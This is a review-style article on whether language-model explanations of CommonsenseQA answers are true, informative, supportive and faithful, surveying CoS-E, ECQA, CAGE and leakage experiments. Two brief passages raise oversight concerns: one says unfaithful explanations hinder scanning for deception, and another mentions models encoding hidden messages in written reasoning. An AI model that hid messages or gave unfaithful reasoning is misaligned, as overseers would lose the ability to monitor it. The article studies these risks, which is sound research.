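# Validity of model-generated explanations for commonsense question answers

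## What is being judged when a model explains a commonsense answer?

Given an everyday question, a language model can pick an answer and add a sentence or two on why it is right. Researchers call this a free-text explanation, a natural language explanation or a rationale. It usually reads well, but it may contain a falsehood, restate the question, or fit a different answer equally well. Even a sound argument may have nothing to do with how the model arrived at its answer. These failings matter wherever people use explanations to decide whether to rely on a model. In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) add that if explanations reflected a model's inner workings, the people overseeing it could also scan them for signs of bias or deception.

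Everyday questions are convenient for testing models because almost anyone can judge the answers. However, people seldom write down the reasons behind those answers, which complicates the testing.

### CommonsenseQA

Much of the evidence rests on one set of multiple-choice questions, *CommonsenseQA*. Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) built it from ConceptNet, a database that links everyday concepts through relations such as "at location" or "causes". They took a starting concept, such as "river", and three others that stand in the same relation to it, such as "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley". A crowdworker then wrote three questions that mention a river, each with a different one of the three concepts as its answer and the other two as wrong answers. For example, the answer to "Where can I stand on a river to see water falling without getting wet?" is "bridge". The worker added two more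 wrong answers to each question, one from ConceptNet and one they invented. Every question therefore has five choices: the gold answer, which the dataset marks as correct, and four distractors. After other workers checked the questions, 12,247 remained. An earlier version, 1.0, had only three choices per question. Random guessing scores 33% on that version and 20% on the later version 1.11, so results on the two are not directly comparable.

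Close distractors make the questions hard. BERT-large, a leading language model of 2018, answered 55.9% of them correctly, compared with 88.9% for people. When Talmor and colleagues replaced the close distractors with random concepts, the model's score rose to 92.3%. These figures are dated. Siegel and colleagues recorded 79.7% for Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model that is now old too.

Telling the gold answer from its distractors takes knowledge that the question leaves out. Talmor and colleagues went through 100 questions by hand and noted what a person needs to know to answer them. Of these questions, 41% required knowledge of where things are found, 23% of causes and effects, 18% of the purposes of things, and 15% of social conventions. The average question required 1.75 kinds of knowledge.

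This rules out a popular way of explaining a model's answer by highlighting the words of the input that justify it. Highlights work for a film review, where "extraordinarily horrendous" is enough to show why a reader would call the review negative. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a survey of 65 datasets of explanations, notes that free text becomes useful where the explanation must contain information from outside the input. Commonsense questions are such a case. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) gives the example of a question about what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, for which the gold answer is "have fun". No words in the question connect company to enjoyment, so the explanation has to add that eating a hamburger with friends usually means a good time.

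Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, collected both highlights and free-text explanations from people in a dataset called CoS-E. On three-choice questions, their classifier reached 63.8% accuracy with the question alone, 70.0% when it also received the highlighted words, and 89.8% when it received the free text instead. But the people who wrote the free text had seen the gold answer, and 58% of their explanations contain it. Some of the advantage therefore comes from leakage, where the explanation gives the answer away, rather than from added knowledge.

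### Four questions about one explanation

An explanation can be judged on whether it is true, whether it adds knowledge beyond the question and answer, whether it supports the chosen answer over the others, and whether it reflects what led the model to that answer. A single rating of "quality" mixes these criteria together, even though an explanation can do well on one and badly on another.

In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers to judge several qualities of an explanation separately. The workers first judged whether the explanation was true, without seeing the question it belonged to. They then saw the question and its gold answer, and judged whether the explanation added any fact or reasoning. If it did, they judged whether the new material was relevant to justifying the answer. The questionnaire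 draws on an older distinction between validity and utility. A vacuous explanation, which restates the question with the answer filled in, may be correct but useless.

An explanation can be relevant to the answer and still not support it over the alternatives. The workers in that study never saw the distractors, so they could not notice when an explanation also fitted one of them. *Explanations for CommonsenseQA* (Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues, 2021) introduces ECQA, a dataset of human-written explanations meant to justify the gold answer and refute each of the other four.

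One of their questions, "Where is a frisbee in play likely to be?", shows the differences. The choices are "outside", "park", "roof", "tree" and "air", and the gold answer is "air". The last explanation in the table is a shortened version of the one in ECQA, and the other three are made up for illustration.

| Explanation of the answer "air" | Is it true? | Does it add anything? | Does it support "air" over the others? |
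|---|---|---|---|
| A frisbee is lighter than air, so it hovers above the players during a game. | No | Yes | It would, if it were true |
| A frisbee in play is likely to be in the air. | Yes | No | No |
| A frisbee is a plastic toy that people usually throw outdoors. | Yes | Yes | No, it fits "outside" and "park" at least as well |
| A frisbee is a disc for skimming through the air. It can be outside or in a park at any time, and on a roof or in a tree after play. | Yes | Yes | Yes |

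The CoS-E explanation for the same question, "A frisbee floats on air", is harder to classify. It is loosely true and adds something about how frisbees move, but it doesn't rule out "park", since a frisbee floating over a park is still in the park. One could object to the ECQA text on similar grounds. A frisbee in flight is normally outside as well, and "air" is the best answer only because it most clearly distinguishes a frisbee in play from one lying on the grass. In their rating study, Wiegreffe and colleagues found CommonsenseQA questions with several correct or nearly identical choices. On such questions, an explanation's support for one answer over the others can only be a matter of degree.

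### Why reading cannot settle faithfulness

The table has no column for the fourth question because the wording of an explanation does not determine its answer. Suppose that a model picks "air" and outputs the ECQA explanation word for word. The model may have relied on information about how a thrown disc moves. It may instead have a bias towards the last choice in a list, which is "air" here, or it may have learned that "frisbee" and "air" often occur close together in text. The explanation is faithful only if the movement of the disc played the role that the explanation gives it. Conversely, the false explanation in the table's first row would be faithful if a model's answer did rest on the error that frisbees are lighter than air.

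Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need it. Readers can, however, judge whether an explanation is convincing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls this property plausibility and defines it as being convincing towards the model's prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct or the explanation faithful. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the danger, a judge receives a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and acts on the explanation in the belief that it gives the model's actual grounds.

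Convincing explanations may still tend to be more faithful. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between the two qualities on two tasks, with GPT-4o judging how convincing the explanations were, but cautions that the sample was small. Even a strong correlation would not show whether a particular explanation is faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that tests of faithfulness should not use gold answers, because a model's wrong answers have causes just as its right ones do. If a model answers "park" because people often play with frisbees in parks, and gives that as its reason, its explanation is faithful even if the answer is marked wrong. They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation short enough to read simplifies what happened inside the model, so a critic can always find a case where the explanation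 and the model's actual process differ. It is more useful to ask how faithful explanations are, for which models and on which kinds of input.

### Explaining before or after the answer

A model can write its explanation before it answers (explain-then-predict) or afterwards (predict-then-explain). Rajani and colleagues tried both orders on CommonsenseQA. For explain-then-predict, they gave the model the question and the choices, followed by "commonsense says", and a separate classifier used the model's explanation to choose an answer. For predict-then-explain, they gave the model the question, the choices and an answer, followed by "because". Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, is explain-then-predict.

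The finished text often doesn't show whether the explanation or the answer came first. Rajani and colleagues found that the two orders often produced identical or only slightly different explanations. For a question about where a hiker put the food, with the gold answer "backpack", their model wrote in the first set-up that a backpack is a place to store food and supplies, and in the second that a backpack is used to carry them.

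Whether the explanation comes before or after the answer determines which kinds of faithfulness it can have. Siegel and colleagues distinguish two kinds. Explanatory faithfulness means that the explanation correctly describes the factors behind the answer, which is possible in either order. Causal faithfulness means that the answer depends on the explanation, which is possible only if the explanation comes first. If the model gives the same answer after someone deletes or alters the explanation, the answer did not depend on it.

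An explanation can correctly describe why a model chose an answer without having influenced the choice, and the reverse is also possible. A model might choose "air" because frisbees fly, then correctly report that reason afterward. Or it might write a sentence about how frisbees fly and then choose "air" only because the word appears in that sentence. In this second case the answer does depend on the explanation, but a reader who took the sentence at face value would misunderstand how. Siegel and colleagues mention more remote versions of the second case, in which models come to use words differently from people, either through gradual drift or because training rewards hidden messages.

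Some systems are designed so that the answer depends causally on the explanation. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) includes an explain-then-predict model for a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One network writes an explanation, and a second chooses the label from that explanation alone. A model that uses chain of thought still has the question as input when it answers, so its answer may not depend on the reasoning it has written. Even the two-network design leaves doubt about when the answer is chosen. Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020) pointed out that a model that explains first must already have reached some answer, at least implicitly, to have something to explain.

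### Explaining the gold answer or the model's own

Many studies give the model the gold answer and ask it to explain that answer, instead of letting it choose its own. Aggarwal and colleagues treat explaining the gold answer as a separate task from explaining a model's prediction, and suggest that it may be the more meaningful of the two for commonsense questions.

Wiegreffe and colleagues also supplied the gold answer in their rating study because, in pilot tests, they found it hard to judge an explanation fairly when they disagreed with the answer it supported. Earlier researchers had avoided this problem by rating only explanations of correct predictions, but that may make a model look better than it is because it excludes the questions the model gets wrong. Supplying the gold answer keeps every question in the sample. Wiegreffe and colleagues told crowdworkers to treat the gold answer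 as correct even if they disagreed with it.

When a model is given the correct (gold) answer and asked to explain it, ratings of the explanation don't directly measure faithfulness, because the model didn't choose the answer. In one study, researchers had GPT-3 explain gold answers and, separately, answer the questions itself. It got 50.8% of the CommonsenseQA questions right. On most of the rated qualities, its explanations of the gold answer scored about as well for questions it had answered wrongly as for those it had answered correctly. The researchers concluded that GPT-3's explanations were not faithful enough for real-world use. It is probably safer to conclude only that a good explanation of the gold answer is weak evidence that the model would have reached that answer, let alone for the reason stated.

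Comparing a model's explanations with human-written ones has a similar limit. The human explanations justify the gold answer, and Siegel and colleagues note that several justifications may be equally good, while a model may rely on something else, such as an accidental pattern in the data. A close match with the human text suggests that an explanation is sensible, but it doesn't show whether the explanation is faithful to how the model reached its answer.

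### Tasks used for comparison

Findings on CommonsenseQA do not always carry over to other tasks. Four others serve as comparisons. e-SNLI, from Camburu and colleagues, pairs a sentence task with human-written explanations. *SemEval-2020 Task 4* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2020) introduced ComVE, in which a model must pick which of two similar sentences defies common sense and explain what is wrong with it, given, for example, "John puts a turkey into a fridge" and "John puts an elephant into a fridge". *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) introduced StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions take several facts to answer and do not name the steps. Answering the title question requires comparing Aristotle's lifetime with the date of the laptop's invention. *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues, 2018) introduced OpenBookQA, whose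 four-choice elementary science questions combine a textbook fact with common knowledge, for example that metal conducts heat and that a steel spoon is metal.

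## What do the human-written explanations in CoS-E and ECQA contain?

Researchers use human-written explanations to train models and to judge their output. For CommonsenseQA, these explanations come mainly from CoS-E and ECQA, which cover the same 10,962 questions but differ greatly in quality. CoS-E explanations are often empty or irrelevant, while ECQA explanations usually offer relevant knowledge but dismiss some of the wrong choices for weak or false reasons. A model that imitated either dataset perfectly would reproduce its flaws.

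### Collecting CoS-E

Rajani and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw a question, its choices and the gold answer, with the prompt "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?" The worker highlighted the relevant words in the question and then wrote a short explanation. Only one worker explained each question, so the dataset can't be used to measure how much different people's explanations of the same question vary.

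Quality control was largely automatic. The web form required workers to highlight something and write at least four words, and it rejected text that only copied part of the question or a choice. Afterwards the researchers searched for explanations that used stock phrases such as "is the only option that is obvious", deleted them and collected new ones. These checks could catch a few predictable kinds of low-effort answer, but a worker who typed four unrelated words would have passed them all.

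Like CommonsenseQA, CoS-E has two versions. Version 1.0 contains 8,560 explanations and version 1.11 contains 10,962. The later explanations are shorter, averaging 9 tokens (words or parts of words) compared with 16 in version 1.0, according to *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* (Yao, Sen and colleagues, 2023). The examples that open Rajani and colleagues' paper, such as "People who are drunk have difficulty speaking", come from version 1.0 and read well. Most of the later criticism concerns version 1.11 and may apply less strongly to version 1.0.

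Rajani and colleagues analyzed version 1.0 of CoS-E. They found that 58% of explanations contain the gold answer and 23% use no word from any of the choices. Many explanations name a distractor, often because the worker justified the gold answer by eliminating the others. The researchers took this as a sign that the questions are hard to reason about even for people. They acknowledged that many explanations were still noisy after the checks but considered them good enough to train their own explanation-writing model. They also warned that female pronouns appear disproportionately in negative contexts in CommonsenseQA and that this bias carried over into CoS-E.

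### Nonsense and copied sentences

In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) reported CoS-E explanations that don't explain the answer, which they found while training a model to explain its own answers. One CommonsenseQA question asks what little Sarah thought boys had, and the gold answer is "cooties". The CoS-E explanation is "american horror comedy film directed", which looks like part of an online description of a film called *Cooties*. Another question asks what you fill with ink to print. The gold answer is "printer", and the explanation is "health complications".

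To find out how common such cases were, Narang and colleagues showed 100 CoS-E explanations to five raters each and asked whether the explanation supported the answer. A majority of raters said yes for only 16% of them, compared with 78% of the human-written explanations in e-SNLI. The researchers also wrote explanations for CommonsenseQA questions and compared them with those in CoS-E using BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 100. The score was 0.51, compared with 22.5 between different people's explanations in e-SNLI. Low overlap alone is weak evidence of poor quality because, as Yao and colleagues point out, two people can explain the same answer well in different words. But after looking at the texts, Narang and colleagues attributed the low score largely to the poor quality of the CoS-E explanations.

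Some workers, or perhaps the collection software, also reused the same text for unrelated questions. Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, read all 1,221 explanations in the validation part of version 1.11. They found "Rivers flow trough valleys" attached to 119 questions, including one about where a teacher does not tolerate noise during a test, but it suited only one of the 119. They suspect that it was a default placeholder, and its length is exactly the four-word minimum that the web form required. That minimum cannot have applied to the whole dataset, because the explanation for the printer question, "Health complications", has only two words.

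Other researchers came to similar conclusions. For *COPA-SSE* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2022), one of the researchers reviewed a random sample of 1,200 explanations and judged only a small fraction acceptably relevant and thorough. *REV* (2022), which proposes a way to measure how much new information an explanation contains, also describes many of them as noisy or uninformative. Yao and colleagues nevertheless found that CoS-E explanations can help a model answer questions if it has learned to use them. An explanation can help a model without being useful to a person, for instance because it names the answer.

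### How ECQA differs

Aggarwal and colleagues started from a definition of a good explanation, which CoS-E's workers never received. The definition has four requirements. An explanation should be comprehensive, stating every fact that the answer depends on and the question leaves out. It should be "refutation complete", which means it also says why each of the other choices is wrong or less suitable. It should be minimal, without irrelevant material or repetition of the question, and coherent, so that the facts read as connected prose. Aggarwal and colleagues didn't list truth as a requirement, presumably because they assumed annotators would write down facts.

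Aggarwal and colleagues made the requirements workable by having annotators break each explanation into short statements called properties. Positive properties justify the gold answer, and negative properties refute the distractors. Each property should express a single fact, and removing it should either take away part of the gold answer's justification or leave a distractor unrefuted. The annotators then combined the properties into a paragraph, which is the part most later studies use.

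For example, one question asks what people do early in the day. The choices are "believe in god", "make tools", "skydive", "smoke pot" and "eat eggs", and the gold answer is "eat eggs". The positive properties are that people generally eat breakfast early in the morning and most often eat eggs for breakfast. One negative property is that people don't limit their belief in god to one part of the day, which is a reasonable point. But for skydiving, the annotator wrote only "Skydive is an irrelevant answer", which rejects the choice without giving a reason. The final paragraph repeats this sentence and leaves out belief in god, so it isn't refutation complete, even though Aggarwal and colleagues chose it as an illustration.

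A private firm did the annotation with its own staff. The same annotator handled all the questions built around one concept, which sped up the work and reduced the risk of contradictory statements. Annotators had to write at least one property for every answer choice. A separate team at the firm checked quality, and the researchers also made random checks. The annotations cover all 10,962 questions in the training and validation sets of CommonsenseQA, with an average of two positive and four negative properties per question.

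ECQA's paragraphs average 49.5 words, compared with 6.8 for CoS-E's explanations. An average ECQA annotation also contains 4.75 nouns and 5.22 verbs that appear in neither the question nor the choices, while a CoS-E explanation contains 1.15 such nouns and 0.88 such verbs. New words are only a rough sign of new knowledge, because a writer can restate a question in different words. Still, an explanation with about one new noun and one new verb has little room for a fact that isn't in the question.

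In one of two tests of ECQA's quality, Aggarwal and colleagues had three judges each rate 100 samples, giving 0 for "complete garbage", 1 for partial reasoning and 2 for satisfactory reasoning. The positive properties received the full score in 83.33% of samples and the negative properties in 66.67%. Annotators evidently found it harder to refute four distractors than to support one answer.

In the other test, three different judges compared the ECQA and CoS-E explanations for the same 100 questions. They rated ECQA better overall in 92.33% of comparisons, CoS-E better in 0.33%, and both bad in 7%. Many CoS-E explanations make no sense, so this margin is less impressive than it looks. The researchers shuffled the order of each pair, but a judge could easily tell a 50-word paragraph from a seven-word phrase. The judges even preferred ECQA for minimality in 76% of comparisons, although its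 texts are seven times as long. They may have considered a short phrase that only repeats the question entirely redundant, or their general preference for ECQA may have influenced how they rated individual qualities. The ratings on the three-point scale are therefore better evidence of ECQA's own quality.

Brassard and colleagues controlled quality differently, by restricting the form of the explanations. Their dataset, COPA-SSE, covers 1,500 questions that describe a situation and ask which of two alternatives is its more plausible cause or effect. Workers wrote the beginning and end of each statement and picked the link between them from a list based on ConceptNet's relations, such as "is used for" or "causes". One of the best-rated explanations of why someone replaced the batteries in a dead flashlight was that flashlights use batteries, batteries create power and replacing them restores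 it. The format still allowed nonsense. To explain why making a new friend ended a girl's loneliness, one worker wrote "Making is motivated by loneliness."

Each of the 9,747 explanations in COPA-SSE has star ratings from five people, so researchers can set the bad ones aside. After Brassard and colleagues paid their best workers to write more, 98% of the questions had at least one explanation that averaged at least 3.5 stars out of five, though only 44% of all the explanations did. Researchers can't choose among explanations this way in CoS-E and ECQA, which contain only one per question and no ratings.

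### How much knowledge the explanations add

Sun and colleagues ran several studies of whether the explanations add knowledge, which Aggarwal and colleagues did not specifically ask their judges. The studies gave rather different percentages. The first compared CoS-E and ECQA on 120 questions. Three raters per question saw the choices, the gold answer, and the two explanations side by side, and decided which explanation, if either, provided background knowledge that would help someone answer.

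By majority vote, 85.8% of ECQA explanations and 30.0% of CoS-E explanations added knowledge. Only the ECQA explanation did so for 65.0% of the questions, only the CoS-E explanation for 9.2%, both for 20.8% and neither for 5.0%. These percentages are approximate because the raters agreed only modestly, with a kappa of 0.43 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

People may call an explanation informative simply because it sounds right. To avoid this problem, Sun and colleagues wrote deliberately vacuous explanations for 100 questions to compare with the real ones. For CoS-E, they turned the question into a statement and inserted the gold answer. For ECQA, they also added a sentence that denied the distractors. The vacuous explanation for "Where do adults use glue sticks?" is that adults use them in their offices and not in a classroom, a desk drawer, a school or a kitchen drawer. Raters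 chose which of the two explanations they would give to someone without the necessary background, such as a child or a foreigner.

They preferred the ECQA explanation in 73% of cases and the vacuous one in 9%, rejected both in 14%, and found either acceptable in 4%. For CoS-E, they rejected both in 92% of cases, preferred the vacuous explanation in 5%, and preferred the CoS-E explanation in 3%. CoS-E therefore did no better than text written to add no knowledge. Poor grammar may partly explain this, as many CoS-E explanations are hard to read. For a question about where a human can find clothes that aren't pants, the CoS-E explanation is "dress shop can a human find clothes that aren't pants", which is the vacuous explanation with its words in a worse order.

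In the most thorough of these studies, by Sun and colleagues, one researcher sorted all 1,221 explanations in the CoS-E validation set into four groups, based on whether each explanation added background knowledge and whether it gave away the answer. Three colleagues independently sorted 100 of the explanations. Their agreement was good on whether an explanation added knowledge (a kappa of 0.65) and better on whether it gave away the answer (0.84). The questions in the table are shortened.

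| Adds knowledge? | Gives away the answer? | Share | Question and gold answer | CoS-E explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 4.83% | What is no longer true of a basketball with a hole in it? (full of air) | Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it. |
| Yes | Yes | 6.72% | In which Spanish-speaking North American country can you get great coffee? (mexico) | Mexico is one of the largest coffee production country. |
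| No | No | 43.65% | Why would a person like a large house? (lots of space) | This word is most relevant |
| No | Yes | 44.80% | Where will a cheap book be found? (discount store) | discount shop retail shop |

In all, 88.45% of the explanations add no background knowledge. Without the 119 copies of the sentence about rivers, the figure would still be about 87%. The most common fault is that the worker only named the answer or something close to it.

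In the sorting, fewer than 12% of CoS-E explanations counted as adding knowledge, while the raters in the direct comparison judged that 30.0% did. The two studies used different questions and judges, and the line between explanations that add knowledge and those that don't is not sharp. For example, the sentence about Mexico adds a fact, but a country can produce a lot of coffee without serving it well. Sun and colleagues' abstract and introduction give other percentages, 88% and 93% for ECQA and 7% and 12% for CoS-E, so anyone quoting a figure from their paper needs to check which study it belongs to. All the figures are at most a third for CoS-E and at least 70% for ECQA.

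All these ratings measure how helpful a person would find the knowledge, and Sun and colleagues did not separately test whether it was true. ECQA's explanation for the glue stick question, for example, is partly false. It correctly says that people use glue sticks to stick thin paper materials, but it rules out "classroom" and "at school" because adults supposedly don't go to such places, when teachers do.

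### Guessing the answer from the explanation

Sun and colleagues also tested whether people could pick the answer from the explanation alone. They told raters to imagine that a student had answered an exam question correctly and written a justification. The raters saw the justification and the five choices but not the question, and had the option of answering that they couldn't tell. Raters picked the gold answer for 43% of CoS-E explanations and 78% of ECQA explanations. In a similar test by Rajani and colleagues, people reached the gold answer from the CoS-E explanation 52% of the time.

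The higher figure for ECQA is not a flaw, because it is hard to say why a frisbee in play is in the air without mentioning air, and Sun and colleagues note that naming the answer does not make an explanation less useful to a person. But readers can also guess the answer from text that gives no reason for it, as "Discount shop retail shop" does for "discount store". The low figure for CoS-E is harder to excuse, because readers of most of its explanations could not identify the answer the worker was supposed to justify.

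The sentence order in ECQA explanations is another clue to the answer. The explanations discuss the gold answer before the distractors, so anyone who knows this pattern can pick the first choice mentioned without following the reasoning. Sun and colleagues found that models also exploit the order, and they recommend shuffling the sentences before using ECQA for training.

### When the gold answer is doubtful

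Adults do use glue sticks at school, so the annotator had to find fault with a good answer, which may partly explain the false claim about adults and classrooms. The same problem arises with a question about what you want someone to do when you illustrate a point. The gold answer is "understanding", and the ECQA explanation rejects "understood" because it "is a past tense". This objection is about grammar and gives no reason to think the speaker wants anything different.

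In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (2024), Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues estimated how common such questions are. They took 125 questions from CommonsenseQA and paired each one with each of its five answer choices. Five people rated each pair from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), and nobody rated more than one choice for the same question. For 22.4% of the questions, the choice with the highest average rating was not the gold answer. The rate was the same in Social IQa, a set of questions about social situations.

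Palta and colleagues then read the questions that this method had flagged. The most frequent faults were ambiguity and choices that did not fit the wording. One question asks what you might do plenty of when you watch a film with friends, and the choices include "enjoy stories", "pass time" and "have fun", all of which they considered acceptable. Another asks in which regions of a town you would have found a dime store, and the choices include "old movie" and "past". A third asks what a person would need to do if a captain died at sea, and the choices are "cross street", "have a party", "experience life", "cross road" and "man crew", none of which they thought suitable. When they read an equal number of questions that the method had not flagged, they found no prominent fault in the great majority.

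A flagged question can still have a correct gold answer. Palta and colleagues had other people read the complete questions and choose the best answer. These people agreed with the gold answer on 70.4% of the flagged questions and 92.6% of the rest. Some of the gap between the two methods comes from assuming that the right answer is the one that looks most plausible on its own. When the distractors are close, a choice can be the best of the five without being the most plausible on its own, which is probably true of "air" for the frisbee in play. All the raters lived in the United States, and people elsewhere might find other choices plausible.

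Even so, the number of doubtful questions is probably far larger than ECQA's annotators reported. They marked 32 CommonsenseQA questions, about 0.3%, as ambiguous. Palta and colleagues' estimate, from a sample of 125, could be off by about seven percentage points, but even at 15%, more than 1,500 of the 10,962 questions ECQA covers would be doubtful. The difference is understandable, because ECQA's annotators saw the gold answer from the start and had to justify it, so they had little reason to ask whether another choice was just as good.

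This limits what an explanation of the gold answer can achieve. For the question about watching a film, a writer can truthfully say why any one of the acceptable choices fits, but not that the others are wrong. ECQA's requirements do, however, allow the writer to call a choice less suitable instead of incorrect. For example, a writer could grant that adults use glue sticks in schools and argue that an office is more typical of adults in particular. That argument would be weaker than the one in ECQA, but it would be true. For the question about the captain, there may be no good explanation.

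Doubtful gold answers also make models harder to evaluate. When researchers give a model the gold answer and ask for an explanation, the result may be poor because the question is flawed. A fluent explanation may be worse, since it makes a bad answer sound reasonable. If the model chooses its own answer and gives a good explanation for another acceptable option, it is still marked wrong, and its explanation will not resemble the human-written one.

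Palta and colleagues advise dataset authors to write choices that suit a single reading of the question, and to let people answer that a question does not make sense. The benchmark *LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA* (2026) starts from choices already labelled correct or incorrect and has annotators check each label independently. They say whether they agree with the label and whether they think most adults would, and can answer "maybe" to both. Under this scheme, a question can have two correct choices, and an explanation can support both without a made-up objection to either.

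## Do explanations help models answer commonsense questions?

Models can answer more commonsense questions correctly when given explanations, but not necessarily because the explanations tell them something useful. In 2019, Rajani and colleagues offered a rise in accuracy as evidence that generated explanations capture common sense. Later experiments found that accuracy can also rise because the explanation names the answer, or because of the training or the wording of the prompt. On CommonsenseQA, newer models do about as well whether or not they write out their reasons.

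### CAGE

Rajani and colleagues' system, CAGE (Commonsense Auto-Generated Explanations), has two models. The first is GPT, a language model that OpenAI released in 2018, which they fine-tuned on the CoS-E explanations. GPT received each question and its three choices, without the correct answer marked, and learned to generate the human explanation. It then generated an explanation of up to 20 tokens for each question. The second model, BERT, used the question and the generated explanation to score one choice at a time, and picked the choice with the highest score.

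On the three-choice development set, BERT's accuracy rose from 63.8% without explanations to 72.6% with them. On the test set, CAGE scored 64.7%, ten points above the best earlier system.

With explanations written by people who knew the gold answer, BERT reached 89.8% on the development set. It still scored 84.5% when given the explanation and the choices but not the question, so most of the benefit required no reasoning about the question. With only the explanations that contain no word from any choice, accuracy was 67.6%, less than four points above the baseline.

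They also asked crowdworkers to guess the answer from the explanation alone. People picked the model's answer from 42% of the generated explanations, compared with 52% for the human ones in CoS-E. With three choices, random guessing would succeed 33% of the time. If people guessed at random whenever an explanation gave them no clue, only about 13% of the generated explanations and 28% of the human ones pointed them to the answer.

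It is therefore unclear why BERT gained nearly nine points. GPT's explanations may have hinted at its own guess, since it had learned to imitate explanations that often contain the gold answer. Combining two models' guesses can be more accurate than using one. Rajani and colleagues offered some evidence against this possibility. Only 43% of the generated explanations name any of the choices, and only 21% of those name the one BERT picked. But this count may exclude looser hints, such as "clean yourself" for the choice "cleanness". A more direct test would have been to give BERT the answer GPT would choose, without any explanation, and see whether accuracy rose as much.

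The gain disappeared on the five-choice version of CommonsenseQA, where CAGE scored 55.7% and BERT alone scored 56.7%. Many explanations contained the right answer to questions that CAGE got wrong. For a question about where to store spare linens near your socks, GPT wrote that a dresser drawer is the only place to store linens, but BERT didn't choose "dresser drawers". Rajani and colleagues concluded that BERT wasn't using the explanations properly. For this version, GPT was trained on the later CoS-E explanations, and their poor quality may also have contributed.

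BERT did slightly better, at 58.2%, when it saw human explanations in training but none in the test. Most of these explanations add no knowledge, so their content seems unlikely to account for the improvement. With little more than a thousand test questions, differences this small could also be due to chance. On two other datasets, about what happens next in a video or a story, generated explanations lowered accuracy by 0.6 and 0.3 points.

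BERT's answers depended on the explanations it was given. When the researchers rewrote 50 of them to be misleading, accuracy fell from 60% to 30%, well below the 50% BERT reached without explanations. However, BERT may have relied on single words in the explanations.

### Human explanations without the leakage

A fairer test uses explanations that add knowledge without giving away the answer. Sun and colleagues had sorted the CoS-E validation set by these two properties, so they could measure the effect of each type. They fine-tuned T5-base, a small language model from Google, to answer CommonsenseQA questions, and attached human explanations to between 5% and 100% of the training questions. The baseline model trained without explanations. At test time, every model received the human explanation with the question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

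| Type of CoS-E explanation | Test questions | No explanations in training | With 5% of questions | With all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds knowledge, doesn't give away the answer | 59 | 40.7 | 59.9 | 71.2 |
| Adds knowledge and gives away the answer | 82 | 46.3 | 87.4 | 97.6 |
| Does neither | 533 | 46.0 | 54.7 | 58.0 |
| Only gives away the answer | 547 | 46.8 | 89.0 | 96.3 |

Sun and colleagues report in their abstract that, with leakage controlled for, explanations for 5% of the training questions improve performance by 47.22%. This is a relative increase, from 40.7% to 59.9% in the first row, and amounts to about 11 more correct answers on 59 questions.

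The choice of baseline also inflates the figure. The baseline model had never seen an explanation in training, and the unfamiliar text made it worse. Over the whole validation set, it answered 57.0% of questions correctly without explanations and 46.1% with them. Some of the increase therefore comes from training on the format. Explanations that neither add knowledge nor give away the answer (third row) still raised accuracy by almost nine points. If the format accounts for about as many points in the first row, the knowledge adds about ten. Explanations that only give away the answer raised accuracy much more, by 42 points.

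The abstract reports a 57.14% improvement for ECQA, which is the relative increase from 54.95% to 86.35% on the full validation set. This figure doesn't exclude leakage, and raters judged that 83.3% of a sample of ECQA explanations give away the answer.

The clearest evidence that knowledge helps comes from QuaRTz, a set of two-choice questions about how quantities relate. One question asks whether a box of feathers would be lighter or heavier than a box of bricks. It comes with the statement that the denser of two objects with equal volume weighs more, which doesn't reveal the answer. T5 answered 81.5% of the questions correctly when it had such statements throughout training and testing, and 70.9% when it had none in either. But models that saw statements for only 5% to 20% of the training questions did no better than the model without them.

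Training a model with explanations can also make it dependent on them. When T5 was trained with all the ECQA explanations, with their sentences shuffled, it scored only 38.1% when tested without explanations.

Models did much worse with generated explanations than with human ones. Sun and colleagues trained T5 to write explanations in the style of CoS-E or ECQA, then trained and tested other T5 models with these explanations. Their accuracy was between 36% and 47%, compared with 57.0% for the model trained and tested without explanations.

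### Explanations that people like and models ignore

Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022) examined this gap in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, using a pipeline similar to CAGE. GPT-2 wrote explanations in the style of ECQA, and BERT used them to choose an answer. Random guessing scores 20%. BERT scored 33.8% without explanations and 94.5% when it was trained and tested with human ones. When it was trained with human explanations but tested with generated ones, it scored 25.3% or 23.1%, depending on which version of GPT-2 had written them. It did worse than with no explanations because it had learned to rely on them, and the generated ones were unreliable.

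Further training on generated explanations raised the scores to 46.0% and 46.8%. BERT apparently learned, to some extent, which parts of an explanation were reliable.

This may also help explain CAGE's early success. Kunz and colleagues describe CAGE as trained on human explanations but still working with generated ones, and they suggest that the noise in CoS-E may have prepared it for this. But in the CAGE experiment that gave the large gain, BERT had trained on generated explanations, an approach that also worked for Kunz and colleagues.

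However, their improvement started from a very low baseline. T5-base scores above 46.8% on the same questions without explanations. On e-SNLI, where BERT already scored 89.8% without explanations, generated explanations lowered its accuracy even after the extra training.

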